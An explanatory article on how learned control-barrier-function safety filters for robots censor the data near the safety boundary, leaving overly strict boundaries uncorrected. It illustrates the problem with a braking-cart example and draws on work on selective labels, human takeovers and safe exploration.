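# Missing data near the safety boundary after a learned safety filter is deployed

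## Safety filters, the boundary they enforce and the data it is fitted to

A safety filter checks each action a controller proposes and replaces any that would take the machine out of a region its designers treat as safe. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), a standard introduction to the subject, reports that engineers have put such filters on cars, quadrotors, teams of robots and walking robots. Where designers cannot calculate the edge of the safe region, they can estimate it from records of demonstrations by skilled operators, takeovers (moments when a human overseer seized control) and near-failures. Once the filter is running, it stops most of the events that could show that the estimated edge is wrong, so data become sparse where an error would lie.

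### One control cycle

A safety filter checks the actions of a nominal controller, which pursues the task and may not account for safety at all. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule. In each cycle, the nominal controller proposes an action, and the monitor tests whether the system could still stay safe after taking it. If the action passes, it goes to the motors unchanged. If it fails, the intervention rule replaces it with either the fallback policy's action or another action that passes the same test.

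Filters differ in that last step. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, distinguish action replacement, which discards the proposed action for a safe one, from action projection, which looks for the safe action nearest to the proposal. Replacing the action only at the last possible moment interferes least in principle, but Wang and colleagues warn that it can make a machine jerk back and forth when the nominal controller keeps driving it toward the safety boundary. Projection gives smoother corrections, and the barrier-function filters described below use it.

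*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes if and only if the proposed action would take the system out of the largest region in which it can remain safe indefinitely. That region is usually smaller than the set of states in which nothing has yet gone wrong.

### Failure and the point of no return

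A cart is moving at 0.5 m/s along a straight rail and will fall off if it passes the end at 1.00 m. Its brakes can slow it by at most 1.25 m/s². Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, which is 0.25 / 2.5 = 0.10 m. If the cart is still moving at 0.5 m/s when it passes 0.90 m, it will therefore go over the end even at full braking, although at 0.91 m it is still on the rail and looks fine.

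*Human-AI Safety* (2024) argues that the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no rule now can steer the system into states from which nobody can avert failure. The true boundary is the edge of the set of states from which failure is still avoidable, and it moves with speed. For the cart, it lies at 0.975 m at 0.25 m/s, 0.90 m at 0.5 m/s and 0.60 m at 1 m/s. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they computed the largest safe set for a five-state model of a car on a race track. The set drew inward from the track's edge as speed rose, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

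They could compute that set because the model was small. The standard numerical method divides the state space into a grid, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. On ordinary hardware, it is practical for up to about six variables. Most robots have more than that, and for some systems nobody has written down the equations of motion or even a list of failures.

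### The control barrier function

A control barrier function, or CBF, turns the boundary into a number. It assigns each state x a value B(x) that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the cart the state is its position p and speed v, and a suitable function is the distance left on the rail minus the stopping distance:

B(p, v) = 1.00 − p − 0.4v²

At 0.5 m/s this is simply 0.90 − p. The filter then requires every action to satisfy

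dB/dt + γ(B) ≥ 0

where dB/dt is the rate at which B changes under that action, and γ is a strictly increasing function with γ(0) = 0. B may fall, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks as B does, and on the edge B may not fall at all. A function qualifies as a CBF only if, at every state in the region, at least one available action meets the condition.

Ames and colleagues trace the requirement at the edge to work by Nagumo in the 1940s. Some later versions extended it inward by forbidding B to decrease anywhere. That kept systems safe, but it also confined them to whatever inner level they had already reached, so a cart 0.50 m from the edge could never move closer. The γ term removes that restriction. The main theorem about CBFs is that, under mild smoothness conditions, any controller meeting the inequality keeps a system inside the region if it starts there.

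To apply the condition, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle. Suppose the state changes according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, f describes how the system moves by itself and g describes how the action pushes it. The filter then chooses the u that

minimises ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + γ(B(x)) ≥ 0

Here u_nom is the nominal controller's proposal, and the term with the gradient ∇B is dB/dt written out. The objective is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear in u, so the problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve fast enough for real-time control. The solution is the proposal itself if it meets the constraint, and otherwise the nearest action that does.

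For the cart, u is acceleration. If γ(B) is a constant γ times B, the constraint reduces to the upper limit u ≤ 1.25 × (γB/v − 1). With γ set to 10 per second and the cart moving at 0.5 m/s, the limit at 0.80 m is 1.25 m/s², so the cart may still speed up. At 0.85 m the limit is zero, so the cart may not speed up. At 0.88 m it must brake at 0.75 m/s² or more, and at 0.90 m it must brake as hard as it can.

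This B is exact because it contains both the rail's length and the strength of the brakes. Omitting either one moves the edge. On the race track, Wang and colleagues built one barrier function by a common method that ignores limits on acceleration, and it counted as safe many states outside the largest safe set. An edge outside the true boundary is too permissive. An edge inside it is too strict, which is the easier error to make on purpose. Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022), in *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function*, note that designers can usually find a conservative CBF that recovers only part of the true safe set, even when they cannot find a good one.

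### From labels to a boundary

When nobody can write B down, researchers train a neural network to play its part. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, give tailgating as an example of a failure that drivers avoid but engineers struggle to specify. Their training procedure, like most, needs some states labelled safe and some labelled unsafe, and it minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

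- for each safe state, max(0, ε − B), which is positive unless B is at least a small margin ε above zero;
- for each unsafe state, max(0, ε + B), which is positive unless B is at least ε below zero;
- for each recorded step from one safe state to another, max(0, ε − dB/dt − γB), which is positive unless the action taken met the CBF condition with room to spare.

The first two penalties place the edge somewhere between the two groups of labels. The third makes the function usable in a filter, since a network that only sorted states into safe and unsafe could mark out a region that no action can keep the system in. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes another problem with sorting alone, for filters that work on learned representations of camera images. A function trained from a safe/unsafe classifier lacks smooth slopes, and the filter cannot compare the safety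 of two actions until the system is about to become unsafe.

The fit depends on safe and unsafe labels, and both are hard to obtain. A state is safe only if the system can avoid failure from there onward, so labelling it correctly requires some knowledge of the true boundary, as Wang and colleagues point out. One solution is to leave out doubtful states. In a simulated navigation task, Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, labelled states inside a circular obstacle unsafe and states at least 3 units away from it safe, and did not train on the ring between. Inside such a ring, the margins, the weights and the smoothness of the network determine where B crosses zero, rather than the data.

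Demonstrations pose a different problem, because a competent operator rarely enters an unsafe state and so supplies only safe labels. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) creates the unsafe labels artificially. The method draws a small ball around every state the expert visited, samples points from a thin layer just outside the union of the balls, and forces B to be negative at those points. In one test, the experts were people steering two simulated drones past each other through a video-game interface. With enough samples and known dynamics, the method gives a proof of safety, but the fitted region can never extend beyond the neighbourhood of the states the expert visited. If an expert always turns the cart round at 0.60 m, the edge ends up near 0.60 m however long the rail is.

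Yang and Sibai infer the unsafe states instead, by comparing the expert's path with the path a task-only controller would have taken. They presume that states the controller would have entered and the expert avoided are unsafe. In four simulated systems, their filter did about as well as one trained on the same data with correct labels. However, the demonstrations came from barrier functions the researchers had designed, so the tests did not include the habits or nervousness of human experts. They acknowledge that if an expert strays from the task-only path for reasons other than safety, the method will learn safe states as unsafe.

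Takeovers involve that kind of expert. Suppose a person watches the cart during its trial runs at 0.5 m/s. She lets it reach 0.79 m, but on several runs she takes control at 0.81 m and brakes. An engineer labels the states up to 0.79 m safe and the takeover states unsafe, and the trained function crosses zero at 0.80 m. For simplicity, suppose the trained function is the true function lowered by 0.10 at every speed, so B_fit = B − 0.10.

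| Line | Position at 0.5 m/s | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1.00 m | The end of the rail |
| True boundary (point of no return) | 0.90 m | The end of the rail and the strength of the brakes |
| Fitted boundary | 0.80 m | Where the overseer took over |

The label at 0.81 m wrongly marks that position as unsafe. Full braking from there stops the cart at 0.91 m, with 9 cm of rail left. The label accurately records when a careful person stopped trusting the machine, but training treats it as a fact about physics. A near-failure would have been more informative. If a cart had begun full braking at 0.88 m and stopped at 0.98 m, it would have shown that 0.88 m was still inside the true boundary, but the trial runs contain no such event.

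Checking the rate condition does not reveal the mistake either. B_fit satisfies it just as well as B does, because a cart that stays 0.10 m further back than necessary can keep doing so. Wang and colleagues note that one system can have many valid CBFs, each with its own safe set, which is often smaller than the largest possible.

### Where the filtered cart spends its time

Using B_fit in the quadratic program moves every position from the earlier calculation back by 0.10 m. The cart can hold 0.5 m/s up to 0.75 m, where the filter starts to slow it down. If the nominal controller keeps pushing forward, the filter lets B_fit shrink by at most about 63 per cent every tenth of a second, so the cart approaches the fitted boundary more and more slowly without crossing it. Oh and colleagues describe CBF filters in general as smoothly slowing any approach to the boundary. They also cite earlier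 reports that a task controller with no information about its filter may keep attempting unsafe actions, which repeatedly brings the system back to the boundary.

The log of a working cart will therefore contain many states just inside the fitted boundary and almost none beyond it. Ames and colleagues note that noise and modelling errors can push a real system slightly outside, after which the same condition draws it back, so the log may include a few readings such as 0.5 m/s at 0.81 m. It will also include positions between 0.80 and 0.90 m, because a braking cart rolls through them, but at lower speeds. At 0.85 m, the filter permits no more than about 0.35 m/s. The log will not include a cart doing 0.5 m/s at 0.85 m, although that cart could still stop with 5 cm to spare.

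Tabbara and Sibai, whose own filter also steers away from states unlike its training data, observe that any deployed filter changes the system's actions and therefore which states it visits. Repeated rounds of running, labelling and retraining can make the training data match the visited states again, as researchers often assume they will, and still leave the boundary wrong, since the two may agree perfectly on everything up to 0.80 m.

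The cart is a convenient test case because anyone can work out the right answer by hand. A network trained on labels does not contain the length of the rail or the strength of the brakes, and estimating the brakes' strength from the log would require runs that vary enough to reveal it, a condition engineers call persistent excitation. What can an engineer still learn about the band from 0.80 to 0.90 m from the running cart's log alone?

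## What stops being recorded once the filter is running

The filtered cart's log gives an engineer a lower limit on the rail's length and no other information about the band from 0.80 to 0.90 m. B_fit reaches zero at 0.90 m for a cart at rest, so every filtered run ends with the cart stopped at or before that point. If someone replaced the 1.00 m rail with a 2.00 m one and left the filter alone, every line of the log would be the same, even though the point of no return at 0.5 m/s would have moved from 0.90 to 1.90 m. An engineer could measure the rail, but there is no similar shortcut for a system whose failures nobody can specify.

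### Censoring

Censoring is the loss of an outcome because the filter blocked the action that would have revealed it. To make this exact, let x be a position and speed that the nominal controller is heading for. Let Y* be 1 if a cart that reaches x can no longer avoid going off the end, and 0 if it can. Let Z be 1 if the filter lets the cart reach x, and 0 if it intervenes first. The log can then hold only

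Y = Z × Y*

The outcome at x is censored when Z = 0. The rail and the brakes still determine the value of Y*, but nobody observes it. For example, the filtered cart's log is missing the case of 0.5 m/s at 0.85 m, where Z = 0. Y* is also 0 there because the cart could still stop.

Y is 0 both when the cart arrived and did not fall and when it never arrived. An engineer who stores Y without Z therefore records every blocked case as safe, including 0.5 m/s at 0.95 m, from which the cart would certainly fall.

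### Failures, near-failures and takeovers

A failure can prove that a state lies outside the true boundary. If a cart brakes fully from 0.92 m at 0.5 m/s and still goes over the end, it braked too late. The filter begins slowing the cart at 0.75 m, so runs like this no longer occur. Some failures can still happen, for example after a brake fault or where the fitted boundary is too permissive. A filter with its edge at 0.95 m would let the cart pass the point of no return, and the log would record the fall. Censoring therefore hides an overly strict boundary far better than an overly permissive one.

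The filter reduces records of near-failures the most, and near-failures locate the boundary better than takeovers do. The filter always leaves at least 10 cm of rail, so a team that counts any stop within 5 cm of the end as a near-failure would record none once it switched the filter on.

Filter activations cannot replace the missing outcome data, because the filter computes them from B_fit. Suppose the cart is at 0.76 m and the nominal controller proposes to hold 0.5 m/s. The filter makes the cart brake at 0.25 m/s² or more, and the log gains an entry with a time and a place, much like a near-miss. The filter would have done the same on a 2.00 m rail, so the entry does not show whether the proposed action would have been unsafe. An engineer who uses activations as unsafe labels trains the function on its own output.

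The filter can also reduce the number of recorded takeovers. In the trial runs, the overseer took control at 0.81 m, with the cart moving at 0.5 m/s. With the filter on, a cart whose controller keeps pushing forward passes 0.81 m at about 0.44 m/s and is already braking at roughly 0.8 m/s². The overseer then has little reason to take control, and if she doesn't, the log records no takeover.

Researchers often treat a lack of intervention as approval. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system in which a person watches a robot arm and takes over when it goes wrong, providing data for the next version of its controller. Sirius gives no weight to the 15 robot actions before each takeover, about two seconds' worth, because the person evidently disliked them. It treats the robot's other actions as normal behaviour worth learning from.

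Treating the absence of an intervention as evidence of safety is reasonable when the human overseer is the only safeguard. Suppose that, at a given position and speed, she leaves 95 per cent of safe carts alone but only 10 per cent of doomed ones. Each run in which she doesn't intervene then multiplies the odds that the state is safe by 9.5. Once the filter acts first, the cart no longer reaches that position and speed, so she doesn't intervene whether the state is safe or not. The multiplier is then 1, and the odds stay the same however many runs pass without an intervention.

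A takeover also censors the data, because when the overseer brakes at 0.81 m, nobody learns what would have happened if she had waited. Liu and colleagues report that their deployment data consist only of runs that eventually complete the task, since a person rescued those that would otherwise have failed.

The takeovers that remain under a filter may have little to do with danger. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm through 24 training runs on three tasks. The robot's individual actions looked much the same whether or not people took over, but before takeovers it had made little progress over the preceding steps. On held-out data, a model that predicts a takeover when progress stalls caught 61 per cent of real takeovers, against 45 per cent for a model that reacts to poor individual actions. It was also wrong about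 five of every six takeovers it predicted, so stalling is only part of the explanation. These were simulated tabletop tasks in which mistakes had no consequences, and a person guarding a real cart might behave differently. But if an impatient overseer took control of a filtered cart creeping along at 0.88 m, that would add an unsafe label that reflects the filter's caution.

### Imbalance, shift and rarity

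Other problems also leave few records near a boundary, and they have remedies that do not work on censoring.

Class imbalance means that one kind of label greatly outnumbers another. In the data of Teegavarapu and colleagues, a random guesser set to the real takeover rate was right 8.4 per cent of the time when it predicted a takeover. The real rate must therefore be close to 8.4 per cent, so a model that never predicts a takeover would be right about 92 per cent of the time. Researchers handle this by changing the score or the weights. Sirius weights each class of sample by its desired share divided by its actual share, with a desired share of one half for takeovers. If takeovers make up 5 per cent of the data, each one gets a weight of ten. An engineer could do the same if three runs out of a thousand had gone past 0.85 m at 0.5 m/s, but the filtered log contains no such runs to reweight.

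In ordinary distribution shift, conditions in use differ from conditions in training. Suppose the cart carries a heavier load and can now brake at only 1.0 m/s². Whenever the filter commands harder braking than that, the records will show the cart slowing less than it should, so new data reveal the change and help to correct it. However, new data from the filtered cart contain nothing about 0.5 m/s at 0.85 m, and comparing them with the old records shows no difference because both lack that case.

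An operator can observe rare events by collecting more runs. If the brakes fail on average once in 100,000 runs, the operator has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure in 100,000 runs and a 95 per cent chance in 300,000. The chance of observing an outcome that the filter censors is zero in every run, so collecting more runs doesn't increase it.

Running the cart ten times as long therefore distinguishes censoring from imbalance, rarity and changed conditions. Imbalanced or rare cases get about ten times as many records, and records of changed conditions accumulate. The censored case, 0.5 m/s at 0.85 m, still has no records, except for an occasional reading that noise puts just past the edge.

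### Selective labels

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the standard description of the selective labels problem, in which a decision-maker accepts or rejects each case and sees the outcome only after accepting. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if it grants bail. A safety filter has the same limitation. It can log an action it refused, but not what would have happened if the action had been taken.

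The usual correction is to give more weight to the cases that resemble the missing ones. Suppose the filter let through one in 50 of the runs heading for 0.5 m/s at 0.85 m, chosen by lot. The engineer would count each observed outcome 50 times. In general, if a case has a probability e of being seen, then dividing by e gives the right answer on average:

expected value of Z × Y*/e = e × Y*/e = Y*

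A deterministic filter sets e, the probability that an action is allowed, to 0 for every blocked case. The weight 1/e is then undefined and there are no outcomes to apply it to, so no choice of weights can recover the missing data. Random release, which lets through a small, known fraction of the actions the filter would block, would make e positive again.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study how to correct for missing data when measuring the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in algorithms that guide decisions on bail, credit and health care. They can determine this trade-off exactly, for any measure of loss, if selection depends only on recorded attributes and every kind of case has at least some fixed, nonzero chance of being observed (strict overlap). Without restrictions on selection, they obtain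 a range of possible answers, and only for certain measures of loss.

A safety filter meets the requirement about recorded attributes almost perfectly, because it computes its decision from the logged state and proposal, but it fails the overlap condition completely. A human overseer tends to have the opposite problem. She may react to something no sensor records, such as a squeal from the wheels, but she does not step in on every run, so some outcomes are still recorded for cases in which she might have stepped in.

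The lending literature also contains an argument for stopping. In Wei's model, all applicants have the same unknown chance of repaying, and the lender tracks how many of its past loans succeeded. Refusing an applicant adds nothing to that record. If the lender values income now more than income later, the best policy is to lend until the expected gain from continuing falls to zero and then refuse everyone permanently. If it cares only about its average return over an unlimited future, the best policies always keep some chance of lending, however poor the record, because a few bad loans don't change that average. Neither result transfers directly to the cart, since Wei's penalty for a bad loan is small and fixed, while a cart that goes off the rail may not come back. Wei also reports earlier work by Kilbertus and colleagues, who showed that a deterministic rule, such as a cut-off on a model's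 score, can prevent later rules trained on its data from being optimal.

### Retraining on what the filter let through

Repeated retraining may not gradually correct the boundary. The theory in which retraining does settle down is performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the population they predict, as when loan applicants adjust their finances to suit a bank's rules. Its best-known result is that if the population reacts weakly enough, a team that repeatedly deploys a model, collects new data and retrains will converge on a stable model, one that is already the best fit to the data its own use produces. But the result assumes that the team sees an outcome for every case.

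In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) remove that assumption and show how badly retraining can then go. Their example has two kinds of applicant, x = −1 (90 per cent of the population) and x = 1 (10 per cent), and all of them repay. The model has one parameter, θ, between 0 and a maximum B. It estimates the chance of repayment as σ(θx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and accepts an applicant if θx is at least 0.

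With outcomes for everyone, the average loss (the penalty for giving low probabilities to things that happen) is

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^−θ)

The slope of the loss is σ(θ) − 0.1. For θ at or above 0, σ(θ) is at least 0.5, so the slope is positive and the loss is smallest at θ = 0, where the model accepts everyone.

Suppose the lender starts with any θ above 0. It rejects every applicant with x = −1, so its data contain only the 10 per cent with x = 1, all of whom repay. On those data the loss is log(1 + e^−θ), which keeps falling as θ rises, so retraining pushes θ to B, as far from the right answer as the permitted range allows. In the next round the lender rejects the same 90 per cent, and retraining gives B again.

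When B = 3, the retrained model predicts a 95 per cent chance of repayment for accepted applicants and 5 per cent for rejected ones. The loss that the lender can measure drops from 0.69 to 0.05, while the loss over the whole population rises from 0.69 to 2.75. The population has not reacted to the model, so missing labels alone cause this increase.

Valdrighi and colleagues chose the example to show how large the gap can get. Its model is also unusually rigid, because raising one group's score always lowers the other's. A neural network fitted to the cart's log is more flexible, and the proposition can't be used to predict how far off it would be. But the proposition does mean that a shrinking error on the cart's own log is no evidence that the boundary is improving.

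### Bounds in place of missing outcomes

Valdrighi and colleagues handle rejected cases by assuming the worst within limits that the engineer sets. For each case, the engineer states an interval that must contain the true probability of a good outcome. If nothing is known, the interval runs from 0 to 1. The expected loss on a case is linear in that probability, so it is largest at one end of the interval. The model is trained on a smooth upper bound on that largest value for rejected cases, and on the ordinary loss wherever the outcome is known. For standard linear models, one round of this training gives a result within a bounded distance of the full-data answer. The bound shrinks as the share of rejected cases falls and as their intervals narrow.

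The intervals become narrower if we assume that the probability changes by at most L per unit of distance between cases. If accepted applicants with a score of 600 repay 90 per cent of the time, the repayment rate at 599 cannot be much lower.

How much this helps depends on L, which is large for the cart. Suppose its stopping distance at 0.5 m/s is equally likely to be anywhere from 8 to 12 cm. The chance of stopping in time is then 1 up to 0.88 m and falls steadily to 0 at 0.92 m, so L must be at least 25 per metre. With L at 25, looking only at position and starting from safe runs at 0.80 m, the bound guarantees at least a 50 per cent chance at 0.82 m and gives no guarantee from 0.84 m on. If the brakes were perfectly consistent, the chance would drop from 1 to 0 at a single point, and no finite L would be large enough. Safety boundaries often have abrupt drops like these.

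Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on simulated lending, where the slope is gentle. They used real credit-score data to simulate 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Each round's decisions raised or lowered applicants' scores, and the training penalised unequal treatment of Black and white applicants. The average interval for rejected applicants soon narrowed to a width of about 0.1 and ended near 0.08, from roughly 0.16 to 0.24. Their method came closer than the others without full labels to the stable model that a lender with every label would reach.

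The methods that did worse are just as relevant to safety filters. One reused data from earlier rounds and did almost exactly as well as naive training on accepted applicants, so the old data did not make up for the missing data on rejected applicants. A doubly robust estimator, which combines reweighting with a model of the outcomes, diverged. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest that its assumptions may fail when a hard cut-off decides whose outcomes are observed.

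Under a hard cut-off, their method needs a value of L that cannot be learned from accepted cases alone. The main experiments therefore assume that L is known, and an additional one estimates it from a small group of randomly accepted applicants. When they set L 50 per cent too high, the result's distance from the stable model rose from 0.212 to 0.282. When they set it 50 per cent too low, the distance fell to 0.159, but the interval was no longer guaranteed to contain the truth. On a safety boundary, too low an L would make blocked states appear safer than anyone has established.

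### Evidence that interventions thin out

Studies of robots that learn from human takeovers show that records of trouble become scarcer over time. The Sirius trials, now four years old, covered two simulated and two real assembly or packing tasks over three rounds of deployment and retraining. The share of samples that came from human takeovers fell with each round. On one simulated task, the takeovers also became shorter and less frequent. Each round lasted until there were a third as many takeover samples as original demonstration samples, so the robots had to run longer as takeovers became rarer. Only one person supervised each task, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this person's skill and tolerance for risk may have affected the results.

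The mix of records changes along with their number. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separates the frames of a takeover into recovery, in which the person backs the robot out of trouble to a familiar position, and correction, in which the person pushes the task forward. Over four rounds on a simulated assembly task, the total number of takeover frames fell as the robot improved. When people intervened as they saw fit, there were between three and ten correction frames for every recovery frame, and the share of recovery dropped sharply in later rounds. When the protocol required a recovery before every correction, the ratio of correction to recovery frames stayed between one and two to one. Recoveries are more useful for locating a boundary because they start where things were going wrong.

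The training sets leave out even more. Hu and colleagues keep only the human's frames from any run with a takeover, which makes sense for teaching a robot what to do. Sirius ignores the moments before a takeover for the same reason, but an engineer would want those moments to fit a safety boundary.

The third study, *Q-OIL*, is weaker evidence on this point. Its training method gives the robot a bonus for actions taken during takeovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades because the takeover rate goes to zero as training converges, but they do not measure the rate round by round. Their counts of 17 takeovers against 36, on a task in which two robot arms put a bottle into a backpack, compare their method with a rival one.

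In all three studies, the robots needed less help because their controllers had improved. A filter can also reduce the need for help when the controller has learned nothing. Measuring that effect would require running the same controller with and without a filter and comparing the records, which none of the studies does. The real-robot trials in *Q-OIL* come closest because they use a crude filter that clips every commanded motion to a safety box, but they compare learning methods rather than runs with and without the box.

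On the cart, the log of filter activations would at least show which of the two causes made takeovers stop. A controller that had learned to slow down by itself would stop proposing 0.5 m/s at 0.76 m, so activations would fall along with takeovers. If takeovers stop while activations continue at the old rate, the filter is responsible.

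## Why a boundary that is too strict stays where it is

A fitted boundary that is too strict can stay in place for as long as the filter is in use, because the filter blocks the runs that would show the boundary is wrong. If the boundary is too permissive, the system can fail, and each failure is evidence that the boundary needs correcting.

### The cart with its edge at 0.95 m and at 0.80 m

Suppose the trained function is 0.05 higher than the true one at every speed, which puts the edge at 0.95 m for a cart moving at 0.5 m/s. The filter lets the cart hold that speed until 0.90 m, which is already the point of no return, before starting to slow it. If the nominal controller keeps pushing forward, the cart goes off the end about a quarter of a second later at about a third of a metre per second.

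The fall proves that the edge is too far out, but not by how much. Suppose the team moves the edge in by 1 cm after every fall. The cart falls with the edge at 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91 m, and after these five falls the edge is at the true boundary, 0.90 m, and the falls stop. If the team moved the edge 3 cm at a time, the cart would fall only twice, but the edge would end up at 0.89 m. It would stay there, because falls only move the edge inward.

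With the edge at 0.80 m, the log contains no falls or near-failures, and its records are equally consistent with an edge at 0.85 or 0.90 m.

This contrast rests on three assumptions:

- The filter is hard, meaning that it never lets a blocked action through. Noise weakens this slightly. If a jolt carried a cart to 0.81 m and the team relabelled that state as safe, the edge could creep outward.
- The team has no other source of data, such as a simulator, tests with the filter off or a tape measure.
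- Conditions stay the same. If the brakes wore down to half their strength, the point of no return at 0.5 m/s would move back to 0.80 m, and the strict edge would be exactly right.

A boundary over many state variables will usually be too strict in some places and too permissive in others. When the system enters the places where the boundary is too permissive, failures expose the errors and the team can fix them. Errors where the boundary is too strict are not corrected this way, so the errors that remain after a long deployment will tend to be strict ones.

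### Freezing as a fixed point

A fixed point is a value that a procedure returns unchanged. Let b be the edge at 0.5 m/s, let D(b) be the records the cart produces while the filter uses that edge, and let F(b, D) be the edge the team gets when it refits on records D. The edge is at a fixed point if

F(b, D(b)) = b

and it is frozen if it is at a fixed point and also wrong. The estimate decides which data the team sees, and those data return the same estimate.

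Suppose the team keeps its edge b unless a record contradicts it. Then every b from the start of the rail up to the true boundary at 0.90 m is a fixed point, because it never produces a contradicting record. Any b beyond 0.90 m produces falls, so the team moves it. The edge therefore stays at the first fixed point it reaches, which need not be the true boundary.

Engineers often take a stable result as a sign that training has converged, but it is weak evidence here because a cart whose edge sat at 0.30 m would be just as stable. The lender in Valdrighi and colleagues' example was stuck in the same way.

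### Expanding the zone from inside

A strict boundary can still expand if data from inside it provide information about the region outside. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, work out how far a system can explore this way without breaking a safety constraint. They argue that the constraints engineers design for safety filters are usually too restrictive. Their method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), assumes that the team knows which states count as failures but does not know exactly how the system moves.

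An uncertain model represents that ignorance by listing, for each state and action, every next state that might follow. The safety argument requires every list to include the true next state. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the safety constraint and every listed next state also appears in the zone, so an allowed action always remains. The largest feasible zone is the union of all of them. Longer lists make it smaller, because one dangerous next state is enough to exclude a pair.

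The least uncertain model has the shortest lists that the evidence allows. Inside the zone, the team can try every action, so each list shrinks to the actual next state. Outside it, the method assumes Lipschitz continuity, meaning that the outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance between state-action pairs. It deletes a listed next state if no function that obeys this limit and fits all the other lists could produce it.

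SEE alternates between two steps:

1. Compute the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Explore that zone fully and compute the least uncertain model that results.

The lists can only get shorter. A zone that was feasible under the longer lists is still feasible under the shorter ones, so each new zone contains the last. With finitely many states and actions, the process must stop after finitely many rounds. The zone is then the largest the model allows, and the model is as precise as data from the zone can make it. Yang and colleagues call this the equilibrium of safe exploration and note that its zone may still be smaller than the true one.

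Computing the shortest lists exactly is impractical because it is a search problem with no known efficient general method. Yang and colleagues use a test that needs less computation. It deletes a listed next state if, for some other state-action pair, every listed outcome is too far from it to satisfy the limit. The test never deletes a true outcome as long as L is high enough, but it can leave lists longer than necessary and so make the zone smaller.

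### Why expansion needs continuity

Yang and colleagues also prove that a zone cannot grow unless data from inside it change the model outside it. Let Z be the largest zone under the old model, and suppose an updated model allows Z plus some extra piece. Under the updated model, every listed next state from the extra piece lies in Z or the extra piece. If that had been true under the old model, Z would not have been the largest zone, so at least one pair in the extra piece must have lost an entry from its list. That pair lies outside Z, where nobody has collected data, so data from inside Z must have removed the entry.

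Some assumption has to connect the two regions. Yang and colleagues assume Lipschitz continuity, and many earlier methods make a similar assumption by using Gaussian processes, statistical models in which nearby points tend to have similar values. A known formula with a few unknown constants would connect the regions even more strongly.

Suppose the team knows the length of the cart's rail but knows only that full braking slows the cart by at least 0.625 m/s², half the true figure. In the worst case, the cart then needs 0.20 m to stop from 0.5 m/s, so the edge is again at 0.80 m. The team tests full braking everywhere inside the zone and measures 1.25 m/s² each time. Without a continuity assumption, the edge still doesn't move, because nobody has braked at 0.81 m while the cart was doing 0.5 m/s, and the team can't rule out that the brakes are weak there.

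Now suppose that, at any given speed, braking strength changes by at most 2 m/s² per metre of rail. A cart that starts braking at 0.85 m is never more than 5 cm past a position where the team has tested the same speed. Its brakes must therefore supply at least

1.25 − 2 × 0.05 = 1.15 m/s²

and it stops within 0.11 m, at about 0.96 m. The state at 0.85 m joins the zone, the team can test there too, and later rounds bring the edge closer to 0.90 m.

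If the assumed limit on the rate of change is too loose, the boundary stays where it is. Suppose the team allows a change of 62.5 m/s² per metre and records positions to the nearest centimetre. A measurement of 1.25 m/s² at 0.80 m then guarantees only 0.625 m/s² at 0.81 m, which the team already knew.

### How far the zone grew in simulation

Yang and colleagues tested SEE on three small simulated systems, each reduced to a grid of states: a double integrator (a point that a controller speeds up or slows down along a line), a pendulum, and a unicycle steering around a rectangular obstacle. They could compute the true largest zone for comparison, and they report no constraint violations during exploration. For the double integrator and pendulum, they also gave the method the exact model in a small patch around the resting point.

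| System | Assumptions | Share of the true largest zone found | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | Known patch, L = 1.73 (the true value) | 100% | 8 |
| Double integrator | No known patch, L = 1.73 | 0.04% | 1 |
| Double integrator | Known patch, L = 1.90 | 100% | 10 |
| Double integrator | Known patch, L = 2.00 | 1.08% | 2 |
| Pendulum | Known patch, L = 3.00 | 52.05% | 14 |
| Pendulum | Known patch, L = 4.00 | 8.55% | 1 |
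| Unicycle | No known patch, L = 3.00 | 95.78% | 10 |

The outcome depends heavily on prior knowledge. On the double integrator, raising L from 1.90 to 2.00, about 5 per cent, shrank the final zone from the full true zone to about a hundredth of it. The size of the initial lists mattered much less there, and lists five times wider than the default still gave the full zone after 11 rounds. On the pendulum, wider lists did shrink the zone. Yang and colleagues suggest that half of the pendulum's zone is missing because safe exploration may be unable to reach it, or because the test that needs less computation may have left the lists too long.

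These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. In the double integrator, every initial list was centred on the true next state, and a team with a real machine could not do this. The running time also grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs, so Yang and colleagues suggest replacing the grid with neural networks for larger systems.

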